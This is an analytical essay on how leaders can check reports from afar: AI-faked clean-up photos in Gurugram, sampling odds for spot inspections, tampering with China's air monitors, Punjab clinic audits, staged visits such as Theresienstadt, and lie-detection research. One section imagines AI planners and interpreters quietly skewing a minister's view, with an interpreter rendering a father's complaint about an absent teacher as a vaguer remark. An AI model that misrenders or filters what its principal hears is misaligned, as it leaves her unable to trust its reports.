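### From a pit to a total

Suppose a village worker digs a recharge pit, which holds rainwater until it soaks into the ground. The worker photographs the pit with a phone, and an app adds the time and the phone's location before uploading the picture. An officer in the district capital, or a program, approves the entry. This adds one to the district's total and to the national total on the minister's screen.

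The total is right only if each picture was taken by a camera, not made by an image generator or copied from an old file, the phone was where the app recorded it, and the picture shows what the entry claims. The app gets its location from the phone, which the worker controls. A photograph of a hole can't show who dug it, and may not show whether it is two feet deep or ten. So even a genuine photograph doesn't prove the word "new" in the entry, which rests on testimony.

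Approval works only if somebody can recognise a bad picture and has time to look. At one minute each, one officer would need about 2,150 hours to check 129,046 pictures, which is more than a year of full-time work. An officer whose own district gains from a higher total also has little reason to reject any.

The entries add up to the number of pits only if each one records a different pit. A pit photographed from opposite sides would be counted twice unless someone compared the locations. Even with a correct count, the minister would not know how much water had reached the ground.

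### A clean-up in Gurugram

In Gurugram, a city near Delhi, residents complained about garbage on temple land near the village of Kherki Daula. On 7 April 2026, an assistant sanitary inspector uploaded an "after" photograph of clean, evenly paved ground to the city's complaints portal. According to The Indian Express' *AI to fake clean-ups, GPS to skip work*, he had cleared nothing and had used AI to edit the original photographs. He admitted this at a hearing on 1 July, and the city dismissed him.

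The city also dismissed a second assistant inspector, who had used an app to fake his phone's location so that the attendance system would mark him present. A field inspection on 9 April found him absent from his post, and when officials called him he admitted he was at home. The other two dismissals Dhankhar reports in *MCG sacks 4 contractual staff over AI fraud, GPS spoofing, negligence* were for delaying property-tax cases.

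Officials caught the absent inspector by going to look for him. ThePrint's *Gurugram sanitation officer sacked for using AI images to ‘resolve’ issues* (2026) reports that they discovered the fake photograph after a complaint about the garbage led to an exchange between officials. City officials said the man had been manipulating photographs for some time, so he had probably closed other complaints this way.

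Signing photographs with C2PA could have made the editing harder to hide, but it would be simpler for the city to let only the person who complained close the complaint. People who complain about garbage usually live or work near it, and the inspector does not control what they see, so a false photograph would then achieve very little.

### The award to Khandwa

A missing recharge pit in a remote field is less likely to attract complaints. Khandwa, a district in the Indian state of Madhya Pradesh, came first in the country in a water conservation campaign called Jal Sanchay Jan Bhagidari, and in November 2025 received a national award and 20 million rupees.

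By late December, the newspaper Dainik Bhaskar had alleged that 11 ponds and 150 wells claimed by the district did not exist and that some of the district's pictures carried a visible Google Gemini watermark, according to LatestLY's *Gemini Watermark, Wedding Card Photo* (2025). Jitu Patwari, leader of the opposition Congress party in the state, accused officials of using AI to make two-foot pits look like wells and of winning the award with the pictures.

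The district denied this, Deccan Herald's *MP* reports. Nagarjun Gowda, the chief executive of the district council, said officials had found 21 AI-generated images, but on Catch the Rain, a separate portal for education and motivation that had no bearing on the award. The evidence for the award, photographs of 129,046 works, was on the campaign's own portal. Gowda said the national water ministry had verified all of these images and inspected a random 1% of the works in the field. The ministry called the allegations incorrect and misleading, according to News On AIR's *Jal Shakti Ministry rejects social media allegations claiming misuse of images* (2025). The government's fact-checking unit also said Catch the Rain images played no part in the awards, according to IANS's *PIB Fact Check dismisses claims of AI-generated images in National Water Awards*.

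The two portals could explain the watermarks. Someone illustrating a publicity page might leave in a visible watermark that someone faking evidence for an award would probably crop out. Gowda told ThePrint that many of the Catch the Rain pictures were there "for representational purposes" (*Madhya Pradesh IAS officers deny using AI-generated images*), but he also said at a press conference that someone had possibly uploaded the 21 AI images with malicious intent. Both statements could be true if they refer to different pictures.

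His explanation of which portal held the pictures also does not settle whether the ponds and wells exist. Gowda said that only the district collector, the head of the local administration, had access to the portal with the award photographs, so outsiders could not compare them with the sites. The AIDEM's *National Water Award Under Cloud* (2025), which is sharply critical of the state government, noted that no independent inquiry had established wrongdoing or cleared the officers. The ministry has continued to rank Khandwa highly, placing the district second in the country in May 2026, according to ETV Bharat's *जल गंगा संवर्धन अभियान में खंडवा अव्वल* (2026).

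The field check is therefore the best evidence in the district's favour, and its value depends on how the ministry carried it out and what it found.

### What a 1% check can find

Inspecting one per cent of Khandwa's works means making about 1,290 visits. If inspectors choose the sites at random, any one fake has a 99% chance of escaping inspection. But with *k* fakes, the chance that inspectors visit at least one is about 1 − 0.99ᵏ, which rises quickly with *k*.

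| Fakes among 129,046 works | Chance of visiting at least one | Average number visited |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 0.01 |
| 10 | 10% | 0.1 |
| 100 | 63% | 1 |
| 161 | 80% | 1.6 |
| 500 | 99.3% | 5 |

If 500 works were fake, the inspectors would almost certainly learn that somebody was faking works. They could estimate the scale, since finding five fakes in 1,290 visits would suggest a total of roughly 160 to 1,170. But they would not know where the other 495 were, which would stay in the count. To find them, the ministry would have to visit nearly every site or use the five as leads, for example by checking everything the same workers had uploaded.

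If 1,290 random visits turned up no fakes, the ministry could be 95% confident that fewer than about 300 works were fake. This would disprove the local television claim, quoted by The AIDEM, that the 129,000 works existed only on paper. Dainik Bhaskar's narrower allegation could still be true, because if exactly 161 works were missing, a random 1% check would miss all of them about one time in five. In the Deccan Herald report, Gowda says the ministry made the inspections but doesn't say how many works failed.

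The calculation also assumes that inspectors recognise a fake when they visit one. An inspector may not be able to tell that a pond the district entered as new is ten years old. If inspectors recognised only one fake in five, their chance of catching at least one of the 500 would fall from 99.3% to 63%.

A fixed percentage works less well in small districts. In a district with 1,000 works, a 1% check means ten visits. If 5% of the works were fake, the inspectors would have a 40% chance of visiting at least one fake. Raising the percentage everywhere would be expensive. According to the government's press office, the campaign had counted more than 15.8 million structures nationwide by September 2026 (PIB, 2026), so 1% already means about 158,000 visits.

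The check also deters large-scale faking more than small-scale faking. An official who organises 500 fakes can expect inspectors to find at least one. A worker who fakes a single pit to go home early has a 1% chance of being caught, and may take the risk unless the penalty is about 100 times the gain.

These inspections work only if the district doesn't know in advance which sites will be visited. Suppose the ministry sends the district its list of 1,290 sites a week ahead. About five of the 500 fakes will be on the list, and a crew can dig five pits in a week. The inspectors would then find nothing wrong, and the ministry would wrongly conclude that the other 495 were probably real too. If the district chose the sites, it could leave out the fakes and would not need to dig any pits.

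Some inspection dates are public. On 19 November 2026, Nai Dunia's *National Water Awards* (2026) reported that a central team assessing candidates for the next awards would inspect Ujjain that day and Indore the next. Nobody has alleged wrongdoing in either city, and knowing the day helps a cheat much less than knowing the site. A team can still get a fair sample if it draws the sites from the full list after it arrives, but leaders seldom take this precaution on their own visits.

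### Air monitors in China

Automatic sensors remove the need to trust a worker with a phone. China's experience with air pollution shows how much they can improve a government's figures and how local officials can respond to them.

Local environmental bureaus in China used to collect readings from monitoring stations and submit them to the central government, which judged local officials partly on the results. *Effortless Perfection* (Ghanem and Zhang, 2013) examined data from 2001 to 2010 and found that about half of cities reported suspicious levels of PM10 (airborne particles up to 10 micrometres across) around the cut-off for an official "blue-sky day".

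The government then began connecting the stations so that it received readings in real time. The instruments and the method for measuring PM10 stayed the same. *Can Technology Solve the Principal-Agent Problem?* (Greenstone, He and colleagues, 2020) compared reported pollution just before and after the day each of 123 cities automated its stations, 654 in all. Automation would not make the air dirtier that day, so a sudden rise in reported pollution would point to earlier under-reporting.

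Reported PM10 rose by about 35 micrograms per cubic metre, which was 35% of the average afterwards, and it stayed higher. Satellite measurements of haze showed no jump, so the earlier figures had apparently left out about a third of the pollution. Greenstone and colleagues estimated the change separately for 74 cities and found statistically significant under-reporting in 33. It tended to be greater in poorer and more polluted cities. Regulators told them that officials typically selected which readings to report or misreported them.

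Real-time transmission protects a reading from tampering after the sensor has taken it, but officials can still alter the air that enters the sensor. *Strategic Capture of Monitors* (Fisman, Wang and Ye, 2026) describes officials who sprayed water near sensors. In Xi'an, officials stuffed cotton or gauze into the samplers, and sometimes took it out when the readings became suspiciously low.

In 2016 the central government handed the stations to six private firms, which it chose and paid itself. Fisman and colleagues found that cities began giving other contracts to whichever firm ran their stations. The chance of such a contract in a given quarter rose by 16.6 percentage points, compared with a base rate of 12.5%. After a city signed one, pollution readings from its stations fell, but satellite readings did not. The increase in contracts came from cities whose leaders were still young enough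 for promotion. Fisman and colleagues estimate that in cities with these contracts, collusion undid 65% to 130% of any improvement from the reform.

Yang (2026) points out other possible explanations for the findings in *Strategic Capture of Monitors*. A city might hire the firm because it already works nearby. If polluting businesses moved a few kilometres away from a station, its readings would fall without tampering, while a satellite measurement averaged over a wider area might not change. Yang also argues that the reform helped even if collusion occurred, because local officials now had to award real contracts in exchange for manipulation. But some firms' staff did take part in tampering. In Linfen in 2018, people blocked air inlets and blew air at the sensors with electric fans, which cut readings by 30% to 50%. The authorities detained 16 people, including employees of the monitoring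 firm.

Even an accurate sensor measures only one place, and only while it is running. China judged local officials by readings from water monitoring stations, which detect only pollution from upstream. He, Wang and Zhang describe how this gave officials a reason to be strict with polluters just upstream of a station and lenient with others. In the United States, Mu, Rubin and Zou (2021), in *What's Missing in Environmental (Self-)Monitoring*, tested more than 1,300 air monitors for signs that operators had deliberately shut them down when they expected bad air. They found clusters of suspicious monitors in 14 metropolitan areas. A leader who receives an average from such a network should also ask how many readings are missing, and from which days.

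### Clinic inspections in Pakistan

In Punjab, a Pakistani province of 100 million people, health inspectors were supposed to visit every rural clinic once a month. In late 2011, only 23% of clinics had received their monthly visit, and doctors were present at only 24% of clinics during working hours.

The province then replaced the inspectors' paper forms with a phone app that sent results to a dashboard for senior health officials. The app recorded the time and location of each inspection, and the inspector had to appear in a photograph with every member of staff marked present. Callen, Gulzar and colleagues tested the system by introducing it in 18 randomly chosen districts out of 35 (*Data and Policy Decisions*, 2020). To measure its effects independently of the app, they sent their own staff on unannounced visits to 850 clinics across all 35 districts, once before the app was introduced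 and twice afterwards.

In June 2012, 51.9% of clinics in districts with the app had had an inspection in the previous month, compared with 25.5% in other districts. By October the figures were 33.8% and 23.5%, and the difference was no longer statistically significant. Callen and colleagues found no clear evidence that the app improved staff attendance in general.

The dashboard had more effect when it drew attention to particular clinics. If an inspector reported that three or more of a clinic's seven staff were absent, the dashboard flagged the report in red. Callen and colleagues compared clinics just above this threshold with clinics where two staff were absent. At later unannounced visits, doctors were present at 41.3% of the flagged clinics and 23.6% of the others. Other staff's attendance did not change.

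Only the research team knew the exact threshold, so inspectors could not avoid a flag by reporting two absences instead of three. But the main comparison used only 130 reports, and the effect was not statistically significant when the researchers included clinics further from the threshold. A later paper by the same team, *The Political Economy of Public Sector Absence* (2022), found that politicians routinely protected doctors from punishment. A senior official may therefore know which doctor is missing and still be unable to do much about it. The paper also found that the reform improved doctors' attendance more where political competition was stronger.

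The app's safeguards would be weaker today. In 2012, an inspector who wanted to mark an absent doctor present needed somebody to stand in for the doctor in the photograph. An inspector could now add the doctor to the photograph with AI and use an app like the one in Gurugram to fake being at the clinic. Unannounced visits by people from outside the health department would still reveal the doctor's absence.

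## Site visits and who chooses what is visited

The researchers in Punjab caught absent doctors by visiting clinics unannounced. Leaders can also go and look, which is the only way to observe a distant place first-hand. A site visit lets them use several senses at once. A camera in a hospital corridor does not pick up the smell of a blocked drain or the heat of a ward with no working fans. Visitors can also look away from whatever the host is pointing at, or open the next door along. They may also meet people by chance, such as a porter who mentions that the lift has been broken since March.

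A host can remove the advantages of a site visit without lying. If the leader stays in the car, the visit is little better than a video feed. An escort with a tight timetable can keep the leader away from other doors by saying they are running late. To prevent chance meetings with staff such as the porter, the host can send them home for the day or stand next to them. The leader still observes the site first-hand, but sees only what the host has chosen to show.

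### Catherine the Great's journey south

The most famous staged visit is Catherine the Great's six-month journey in 1787 to Crimea and other southern lands that Russia had recently acquired, though the staging probably did not happen the way people tell it. Manovich described roadside facades, but in some more elaborate versions of the Potemkin story, Potemkin's men put up portable settlements on the banks of the Dnieper, took them down once Catherine had passed, and rebuilt them further along for her to see again.

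Modern historians agree that the story of the portable villages is exaggerated. Potemkin did have real towns decorated for Catherine's arrival, as hosts of royal visits usually did. A moving set of house fronts would have had to fool not only Catherine but also her court and several foreign ambassadors who travelled with her, whose job was to report home on what they saw.

The legend may also mislead people about what to look for. A visitor can expose a fake village by walking behind it. But if the host repairs one real village and takes the visitor there, the visitor can explore all of it and still learn nothing about the other villages.

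### Theresienstadt, June 1944

Historians have much better evidence about a staged visit during the Second World War. Theresienstadt (Terezín in Czech) was a fortress town in German-occupied Bohemia that the Nazis used as a ghetto for deported Jews. On 23 June 1944, the Nazis let in three visitors: two Danish representatives and Maurice Rossel, a young Swiss doctor from the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC).

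The hosts had far longer to prepare than the visitors. *What did he really see?* (Palmieri 2026), an article published by the ICRC, describes 22 months of negotiation. The ICRC first asked for access in September 1942, and the German authorities refused. They later postponed the visit five times and gave final permission only four days beforehand. Rossel had arrived in Berlin in April 1944, and his more experienced colleagues were away.

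During the delays, the SS had prisoners plant gardens, paint housing, renovate barracks and rehearse cultural performances, according to the United States Holocaust Memorial Museum (USHMM). According to the historian Fracapane, the preparations also included deporting 7,500 people to Auschwitz-Birkenau in May 1944. The day before the visit, the SS moved some Danish prisoners into better housing, told them how to behave, and threatened to deport them if they revealed anything about the real conditions.

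The organisers planned the route in detail and checked all of it several times beforehand, according to holocaust.cz's *Embellishment and the visit of the International Committee of the Red Cross*. They ordered prisoners to wear their best clothes and banned disabled people and war veterans from the street. Nazi officials stayed with Rossel throughout, and he could not move about freely. The only adult prisoner he could speak to was Paul Eppstein, the head of the ghetto's Jewish administration, who gave a welcome speech.

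Rossel wrote his report in the format he had learned for prisoner-of-war camps, with headings such as housing, food and medical care, and he judged the conditions acceptable. According to holocaust.cz, he also called Theresienstadt a "final camp" from which the authorities did not normally send people elsewhere. This was badly wrong, and a few hours in the streets could not have shown him where earlier residents had gone. He must have inferred it or taken somebody's word for it. Readers could easily have given the claim the same weight as what he had seen, because it appeared in an eyewitness report.

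Palmieri argues that Rossel knew the Nazis were deceiving him. Rossel repeatedly expressed astonishment in the report, for example at food that people could not get even in Prague. Five of his 38 photographs show a fire drill that had little to do with his mission. In another photograph, some of the audience at an outdoor concert look towards the camera instead of the orchestra, which Palmieri suggests may have been an act of resistance.

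The photographs are weak evidence, since people often turn to look at a stranger with a camera. Rossel also refused to retract his report when the film-maker Claude Lanzmann interviewed him in 1979. Even if he did have doubts, readers would have had to infer them from his tone. He could have helped them more by stating at the top of the report that the SS had chosen the route, that guards had been present throughout, and that he had spoken to nobody in private.

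Camps always learned of ICRC visits in advance and could tidy up, so the ICRC normally insisted on private interviews with prisoners. Palmieri thinks it visited Theresienstadt without them partly because it might have lost access to other camps if it had refused. In September 1944, it declined to publicise Rossel's impressions, partly because it feared that Germany would use them as propaganda, according to the Jewish Virtual Library's *ICRC Won't Release Impressions of Theresienstadt*.

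A visit by an important person can be especially useful to a host. The German Red Cross had wanted the ICRC to send Carl-Jakob Burckhardt, one of its most respected members. Palmieri points out that Burckhardt would have seen the same things as Rossel, but a favourable report from him would have been a bigger victory for Germany. Whenever a head of government visits, the host likewise gains from the photographs, whether or not the leader learns anything.

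### Five schools out of 200

Most hosts have much less to hide than the SS did, and can hide it just by choosing the itinerary. Suppose a minister is responsible for 200 schools, 40 of which are failing, and has time to visit five. If her department picks the five, it can choose from the 160 sound schools, and she may not see a failing one.

If she draws the five schools at random, each has an 80% chance of being sound. The chance that all five are sound is about 0.8⁵, or 33%, so she has about a 67% chance of seeing at least one failing school. The exact figure is 67.6%, because she won't visit the same school twice. The table shows how much she loses by letting the department make even small changes to a random draw.

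| How the minister gets her five schools | Chance that at least one is failing |
|---|---|
| The department picks five sound schools | 0% |
| The department picks four sound schools and she draws one | 20% |
| She draws five, but the department may replace one | 26% |
| She draws all five | 67% |
| She draws five from the 30 schools with the most complaints, half of which are failing | 98% |

The minister's chance of seeing a failing school is only 26%, even though the department replaces just one school, perhaps with the excuse that the road is closed. A random draw of five most often includes exactly one failing school, and the department would replace that one, so she would see a failing school only if she had drawn at least two. She would do even worse if the department gave her a list of 20 "representative" schools to draw from, since all 20 could be sound.

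Choosing schools by complaints is the best way to find a failing one, but it would give her a poor idea of how common failing schools are. On average, two or three of her five schools would be failing, and she might conclude that half the schools in the country were. To estimate the proportion, she needs to draw from the full list.

Five is also a small sample. If she drew five schools at random and all were sound, she could be 95% confident only that fewer than about 45% of the 200 were failing. She would need 13 random visits for a 95% chance of seeing at least one of the 40 failing schools. She could send other people on most of those visits, but she would then have their testimony about those schools instead of her own observation.

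As with the 1% field checks in Khandwa, a random draw helps less if the sites learn the result early. A head of government can rarely arrive unannounced, because police have to search the building first. As a compromise, the security team can prepare ten schools drawn at random, and the leader can choose among them that morning. With two days' notice, a head teacher can paint a corridor and send the most disruptive pupils on a trip, but probably can't replace a roof or hire a maths teacher. A visitor should therefore look most closely at things the school couldn't have fixed in the time it had.

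### What managers and analysts gain by going

Executives at Hewlett-Packard called the habit of visiting the front line "management by walking around", and many hospitals later adopted it. Tucker and Singer tested it in the United States in *The Effectiveness of Management-By-Walking-Around* (2013). They randomly chose 24 of 92 randomly selected hospitals to run an 18-month programme and kept the other 68 as controls. Senior managers, including chief executives and heads of nursing, each spent 30 minutes to two hours watching people work in one area, such as intensive care. They also met front-line staff to discuss safety, and then decided which problems to tackle.

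Twenty hospitals completed the programme, which on average made nurses slightly more negative about whether quality and safety were improving. Their average rating on a five-point scale fell from 3.78 to 3.69 in areas with the programme and stayed at 3.8 in similar areas of the control hospitals. After adjusting for differences such as hospital size, Tucker and Singer estimated the effect at −0.17 points, which was statistically significant.

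The managers had enough information. The hospitals recorded 1,245 safety problems in total, and the average area identified 19 and acted on 11. Tucker and Singer suspect that staff became frustrated when managers asked about problems and then did not act on many of them. One emergency department solved none of its problems. Its manager had spent an entire safety meeting asking staff to rank them, which left no time to discuss solutions.

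Results were better in areas where more of the solved problems were easy, and where senior managers took responsibility for more of the problems. In one of the most improved areas, managers saw that the medication room was too small for two nurses to work in together, and the hospital moved it to a larger room. Both findings are only associations, because Tucker and Singer did not randomise which problems the hospitals tackled. The finding about easy problems also comes from just 24 areas in eight hospitals.

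The average result is less discouraging for a leader who visits mainly to learn, because Tucker and Singer measured whether nurses thought care was improving, not how much managers found out. The hospitals would not share data on safety incidents, and some nurses may have given lower ratings because the visits made them notice more problems. But Reitzig and Maciejovsky's laboratory results suggest that a leader who does nothing after one visit may hear less on the next.

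Giroud (2013), in *Proximity and Investment*, studied what happens when managers can visit plants more easily. When Northwest Airlines started direct flights between Boston and Memphis in 1986, for example, managers at a Boston headquarters could reach a Memphis plant without changing planes in Atlanta. Giroud compared 10,533 American plants that new air routes had brought closer to their headquarters between 1977 and 2005 with plants that had not yet benefited from a new route. Investment in the plants with new routes rose by 8% to 9%, and their productivity by 1.3% to 1.4%.

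Investment did not rise before the new routes opened, and the increase became significant only after about six months. This suggests that airlines were not simply adding routes to places where plants were already growing. The effect was also significant only when the route cut at least two hours from a round trip.

Giroud measured travel time and had no record of who visited. Managers may have learned more about the plants, or the plants may have run better because somebody from headquarters could now turn up. Giroud quotes Ray Kroc, who built up the McDonald's chain and could watch one of its restaurants through binoculars from his living room. Kroc said this drove the manager crazy but made the crew work very hard.

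The effect on investment also shrank over time, from 1.3 percentage points before 1986 to 0.5 after 1995, when managers had email and video conferencing. If AI makes leaders trust remote communication less, visits may become more valuable again.

Studies of financial analysts give more direct evidence that visitors learn something, because anyone can compare an analyst's forecasts with the company's later results. The Shenzhen Stock Exchange in China has required companies to disclose visits in their annual reports since 2009. Cheng, Du and colleagues (2016), in *Seeing is believing*, used these records to study 6,651 visits to 931 companies over four years, comparing analysts who visited a company with others who covered it but did not go. The two groups were about equally accurate before the visits, but the visitors' forecasts improved more afterwards, by about 10% of the typical earlier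 error.

Company staff organised these tours, yet the analysts still benefited, and they often had some say in what they saw. One analyst told Cheng and colleagues that if analysts had a good discussion in the morning and asked to see the assembly lines in the afternoon, companies did not refuse. Analysts also arrive with a financial model and know which of its numbers they are unsure about, whereas a minister may only have read about the site on the way there.

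The improvement was larger for manufacturers and for companies with more physical assets, which suggests that both looking around and talking to staff helped. Cheng and colleagues contrast this with an earlier study that found no improvement in forecasts from 75 private conversations between analysts and executives at one large American company. They could not rule out that some Chinese companies gave visitors inside information.

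Visits also take attention away from other places. *You can't have it both ways* (2025) found that site visits made analysts less accurate and more optimistic about the companies they had not visited. If ministers react the same way, one who has just toured five of 200 schools may give too little attention to the other 195 and judge them too favourably.

### AI as planner, interpreter and guide

An AI system can shape what a leader learns from a visit without faking anything physical. Suppose the minister's office asks one to plan her five school visits and keep the driving time short. Forty of the 200 schools are failing, and 37 of those are in remote districts. The other three are among the 60 schools within an hour of the airport. Even if the system picks at random from those 60, the minister's chance of seeing a failing school drops from 67% to 23%. The itinerary would look sensible,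 and nobody would have intended to hide anything.

The system might then write her briefing, which affects what she notices. If the briefing describes a school's new science laboratory, she will probably look at the laboratory and ask about it. She may not notice that a classroom with 31 names on the register has 19 children in it. She could reduce this effect by walking round and writing down what she sees before she reads the briefing.

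At the school gate, a father tells a visiting leader, in a language she doesn't speak, that the teacher has not come since the rains began. The AI interpreter in her earpiece translates this as "attendance has been difficult this season", and she assumes he means the pupils. She has seen and heard him first-hand, but she knows what he said only through the AI's translation. Her office could record such conversations and have someone unconnected with the department retranslate a few of them.

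An AI interpreter could also make a visit more independent. Visitors who don't speak the local language have often had to rely on the host's interpreter, and many people will not criticise an official in front of the official's employee. With an earpiece that her own office controls, the minister could talk to anyone she met.

She might also point her phone at a machine behind the school and ask what it is. The system replies that it is a backup generator and that staff test it every week. She can see the generator, but the claim about weekly tests comes from whatever records the system has read, which the school probably wrote. A year later, she may remember seeing the tests herself.

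If one AI system uses the department's database to plan the itinerary, write the briefing, translate and answer questions, the results may all agree because they share the same errors. Human staff can share a mistaken view too, but the driver might mention that the school down the road has closed.

The minister can get more from the system by asking what she should expect to see if the school's records are true. If the school reports serving 400 lunches a day, it should have a kitchen that can cook them, or a van delivering them at about eleven o'clock. She can then check for herself, so this works even if the AI is wrong about the school.

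### What presence can and cannot settle

Some questions are easy to answer by visiting the site. In December 2025, after a small earthquake in north-west England, a picture that appeared to show major damage to a railway bridge in Lancaster spread on social media. Network Rail, which runs the tracks, stopped trains over the bridge for about an hour and a half while it inspected it for safety, according to 1News' *Trains cancelled over AI-manipulated photo of damaged UK bridge* (2025). The picture was fake, and the earthquake had caused no reported damage. The closure delayed 32 passenger and freight trains.

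The rail minister, Lord Hendy, later told Parliament that Network Rail had treated the picture like any other unconfirmed report, such as a telephone call from a member of the public. According to his answer, reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Railways* (2025), Network Rail sends staff to inspect while it asks drivers and checks security cameras and sensors on structures. As with Trump's call about the aircraft carrier, nobody had to work out first whether AI had made the picture.

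The inspectors had an easy job because they knew which bridge to visit, the supposed damage was large enough to see, and whoever made the picture had no influence over them. A crack inside a pier would have been harder to check for, because a bridge can look sound and still be unsafe. Somebody could generate pictures of 50 damaged bridges in a few minutes, but inspecting them all, at an hour and a half each, would mean 75 hours of closed track.

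Hendy did not inspect the bridge himself, so he relied on the inspectors' testimony, which was good because they had been there and had nothing to gain from calling an unsafe bridge safe. Leaders can usually settle a question like this by sending someone competent, and going themselves would add little.

Visiting in person is much less useful for checking software. Suppose the program at a benefits office underpays one claimant in 50. A minister who visits would see a tidy room and a short queue. If she watched staff process 20 claims, there would be a one in three chance that at least one was wrong, but she would not notice the error, because the screen would look the same as it does for a correct payment. To find it, somebody would have to recalculate the payments from the original claims.

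A visit may also reveal little about finances. A factory can be busy while its owner is running out of money to pay suppliers, and a bank's headquarters may look the same as usual the day before the bank fails. The analysts who visited Chinese companies forecast profits more accurately, but they also had the companies' accounts.

A visitor also sees only one place at one time, so a visit is a poor way to detect a gradual or distant trend. If unemployment rises from 5% to 5.4%, four more workers in every thousand are out of a job. Nobody could notice that by walking down a high street, and the town might be doing better than the rest of the country. At Theresienstadt, the most important fact was where the trains had taken people. To learn it, Rossel would have needed the deportation lists or a private conversation with someone who knew.

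## What questioning people face to face adds

Unlike Rossel at Theresienstadt, most leaders can arrange a private conversation. They still rely on testimony, but meeting in person might improve it. The leader may be surer who is speaking and may learn something from how the person behaves. The leader can also ask questions the person did not prepare for, and check that nobody else is listening or supplying the answers.

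### Knowing who is speaking

A minister who meets her deputy in person knows who he is, which she can no longer take for granted on a call. Meeting in person helps much less with strangers. If she asks to speak to a night nurse and the hospital sends a manager in a nurse's uniform, being in the same room won't reveal the switch.

Checking an identity card gives the minister only limited assurance of who they are questioning. In *Passport Officers' Errors in Face Matching* (2014), David White and colleagues asked passport officers to compare people standing in front of them with photographs. The officers accepted 14% of the photographs that showed somebody else. The minister would do better to walk onto the ward at night and choose a nurse who is giving out medicine to question.

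### Reading a person's manner

*Cues to Deception* (2003), in which Bella DePaulo and colleagues combined the research on how liars behave, found that liars and truth-tellers made almost exactly the same amount of eye contact. Yet people commonly think that liars look away, and The Jury Expert's *Looking for Lying in All the Wrong Places* (2015) reports that gaze is the behaviour people most often link to deception.

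*Accuracy of Deception Judgments* (Bond and DePaulo, 2006), the largest review of how well people detect lies, covers 206 documents and 24,483 people, who judged strangers' statements on the spot without special training or equipment. They were right 54% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. They recognised 61% of true statements but only 47% of lies.

Suppose a minister questions 100 officials, ten of whom lie to her, and she judges them as accurately as the people in these studies. She will suspect about five of the liars and 35 of the honest officials. An official she suspects has a 12% chance of being a liar, up from 10% before she questioned anyone. An official she believes still has a 9% chance of being one.

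Experience does not seem to help much. In 19 studies, police officers, judges, auditors and other professionals did no better than people without such experience at judging the same statements. Having already seen or heard the speaker helps a little. People who had were right 56% of the time, compared with 52% for those who had not.

Bond and DePaulo also found that people judged honesty least accurately from silent video. They did about equally well with sound alone, video with sound, or a written transcript. Those who talked to the speaker themselves were no more accurate than onlookers, but they were more inclined to believe what they heard. A leader who leaves a meeting convinced that someone was honest should allow for this tendency.

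Later experiments also give little support to the idea that seeing a witness live or unveiled helps people detect lies. In *Witnesses Appearing Live Versus on Video* (2005), Sara Landström and colleagues found that observers formed a better impression of witnesses they saw live, but were no better at telling who was lying. In *Less Is More?* (2016), Amy-May Leach and colleagues had women lie or tell the truth with or without a veil. Observers were more accurate when the women wore one, possibly because the observers paid more attention to what the women said.

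A person's manner can also mislead a leader about whether that person is honest. Science News' *Lie defectives* describes a further analysis by Bond and DePaulo, in which participants believed liars who looked credible more often than truth-tellers who did not. People with a strong motive to be believed tend to look less honest, whether or not they are lying. A junior official who has never met a minister and badly wants to be believed may therefore look more suspicious than a deputy who has rehearsed a false account.

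People say they rely on gaze to spot lies, but *Why Do Lie-Catchers Fail?* (Hartwig and Bond, 2011) found that their judgements depend much more on whether a speaker seems competent and sure of the story. These impressions have some value, and the main difficulty is that liars and truth-tellers behave so similarly that there is little to notice. Hartwig and Bond conclude that an interviewer gains more by making the two behave differently than by learning what to look for.

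### Questions that liars did not expect

One way to make liars and truth-tellers behave differently is to ask about something a liar has not thought to invent. In *Outsmarting the Liars* (2009), Aldert Vrij and colleagues interviewed pairs of people who said they had eaten lunch together in a restaurant, though some pairs were lying. The interviewer saw each person separately and began with questions that liars would expect, then asked about details such as where people had sat and asked for a drawing of the restaurant.

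Liars' answers matched each other less well than truth-tellers' answers, but only on the unexpected questions. By comparing those answers, the researchers could correctly classify up to 80% of participants, and the drawings worked best. A minister could do the same with two inspectors who say they visited a clinic together, by asking each to sketch where the vaccine fridge stands. The question has to be about something an honest visitor would remember, because two honest inspectors may well disagree about a detail like the colour of the curtains.

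Vrij, Fisher and Blank (2017) combined studies of unexpected questions and two related techniques in *A Cognitive Approach to Lie Detection*. Overall accuracy with these techniques was 71%, compared with 56% for ordinary interviews. Some of the studies classified statements by measuring their features afterwards. A minister cannot do this during a conversation, so she should expect a smaller gain.

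A second technique is to hold back evidence until the other person has committed to an account. Suppose a deputy says he inspected a pumping station, and the minister has a gate record showing his car was there for only ten minutes. If she begins with the record, he can say it was a quick inspection. She should first ask him to describe the visit, then ask how long he stayed and whether he left the site. If he describes a two-hour inspection, she can show him the record and ask him to explain it. An honest deputy would probably have mentioned the short visit himself, or might explain that he came back later on foot.

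In *Strategic Use of Evidence During Police Interviews* (2006), Maria Hartwig and colleagues had 82 police trainees each interview a person who was either guilty or innocent of a staged theft. All the trainees had the same evidence, but only half had been trained in when to reveal it. The trained half judged 85% of cases correctly, and the others 56%. If the minister could reach 85% with both liars and truth-tellers, she would suspect eight or nine of the ten liars among her 100 officials and about 14 of the 90 honest ones. About 39% of the officials she suspected would be liars, which is enough to justify further checks but not dismissal.

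Thomas Ormerod and Coral Dando compared questioning passengers with watching them for suspicious behaviour at international airports (*Finding a Needle in a Haystack*, 2015). They sent mock passengers with false stories through security among the ordinary travellers. Agents who asked questions to test passengers' accounts caught 66% of the mock passengers, while agents who looked for behavioural signs of deception caught fewer than 5%.

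These techniques work only if the leader has something to check the answers against. To use the gate record, the minister must have obtained it through an independent channel, and the deputy must not know she has it. Bond and DePaulo cite research in which people recalled how they had discovered lies in everyday life. These people usually found out days or months later, from physical evidence or from somebody else, and seldom by watching the liar.

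### Why people keep quiet in front of a superior

Questioning can expose a false account, but subordinates more often say nothing than give one. Frances Milliken, Elizabeth Morrison and Patricia Hewlin interviewed 40 employees for *An Exploratory Study of Employee Silence* (2003), and 85% had at least once felt unable to raise an important concern with their bosses. They often feared being seen as troublemakers or damaging a relationship, and some thought speaking up would achieve nothing.

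Forty people is a small sample, but a larger survey found that silence is common even where it is dangerous. For *Silence That May Kill* (2012), Nadine Bienefeld and Gudela Grote surveyed 1,751 crew members at one airline, who reported staying silent in about half of the situations in which they thought they should have spoken up about safety.

A friendly leader may not overcome this, because employees bring rules about authority from earlier jobs. In *Implicit Voice Theories* (2011), James Detert and Amy Edmondson found that employees believed, among other things, that they should not go over their boss's head, embarrass the boss in public or raise a problem without solid data. A minister who meets staff several levels down is asking them to go over their boss's head, and at a town hall she is asking them to risk embarrassing a boss in public. The rule about solid data discourages the early,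 uncertain warnings she most needs.

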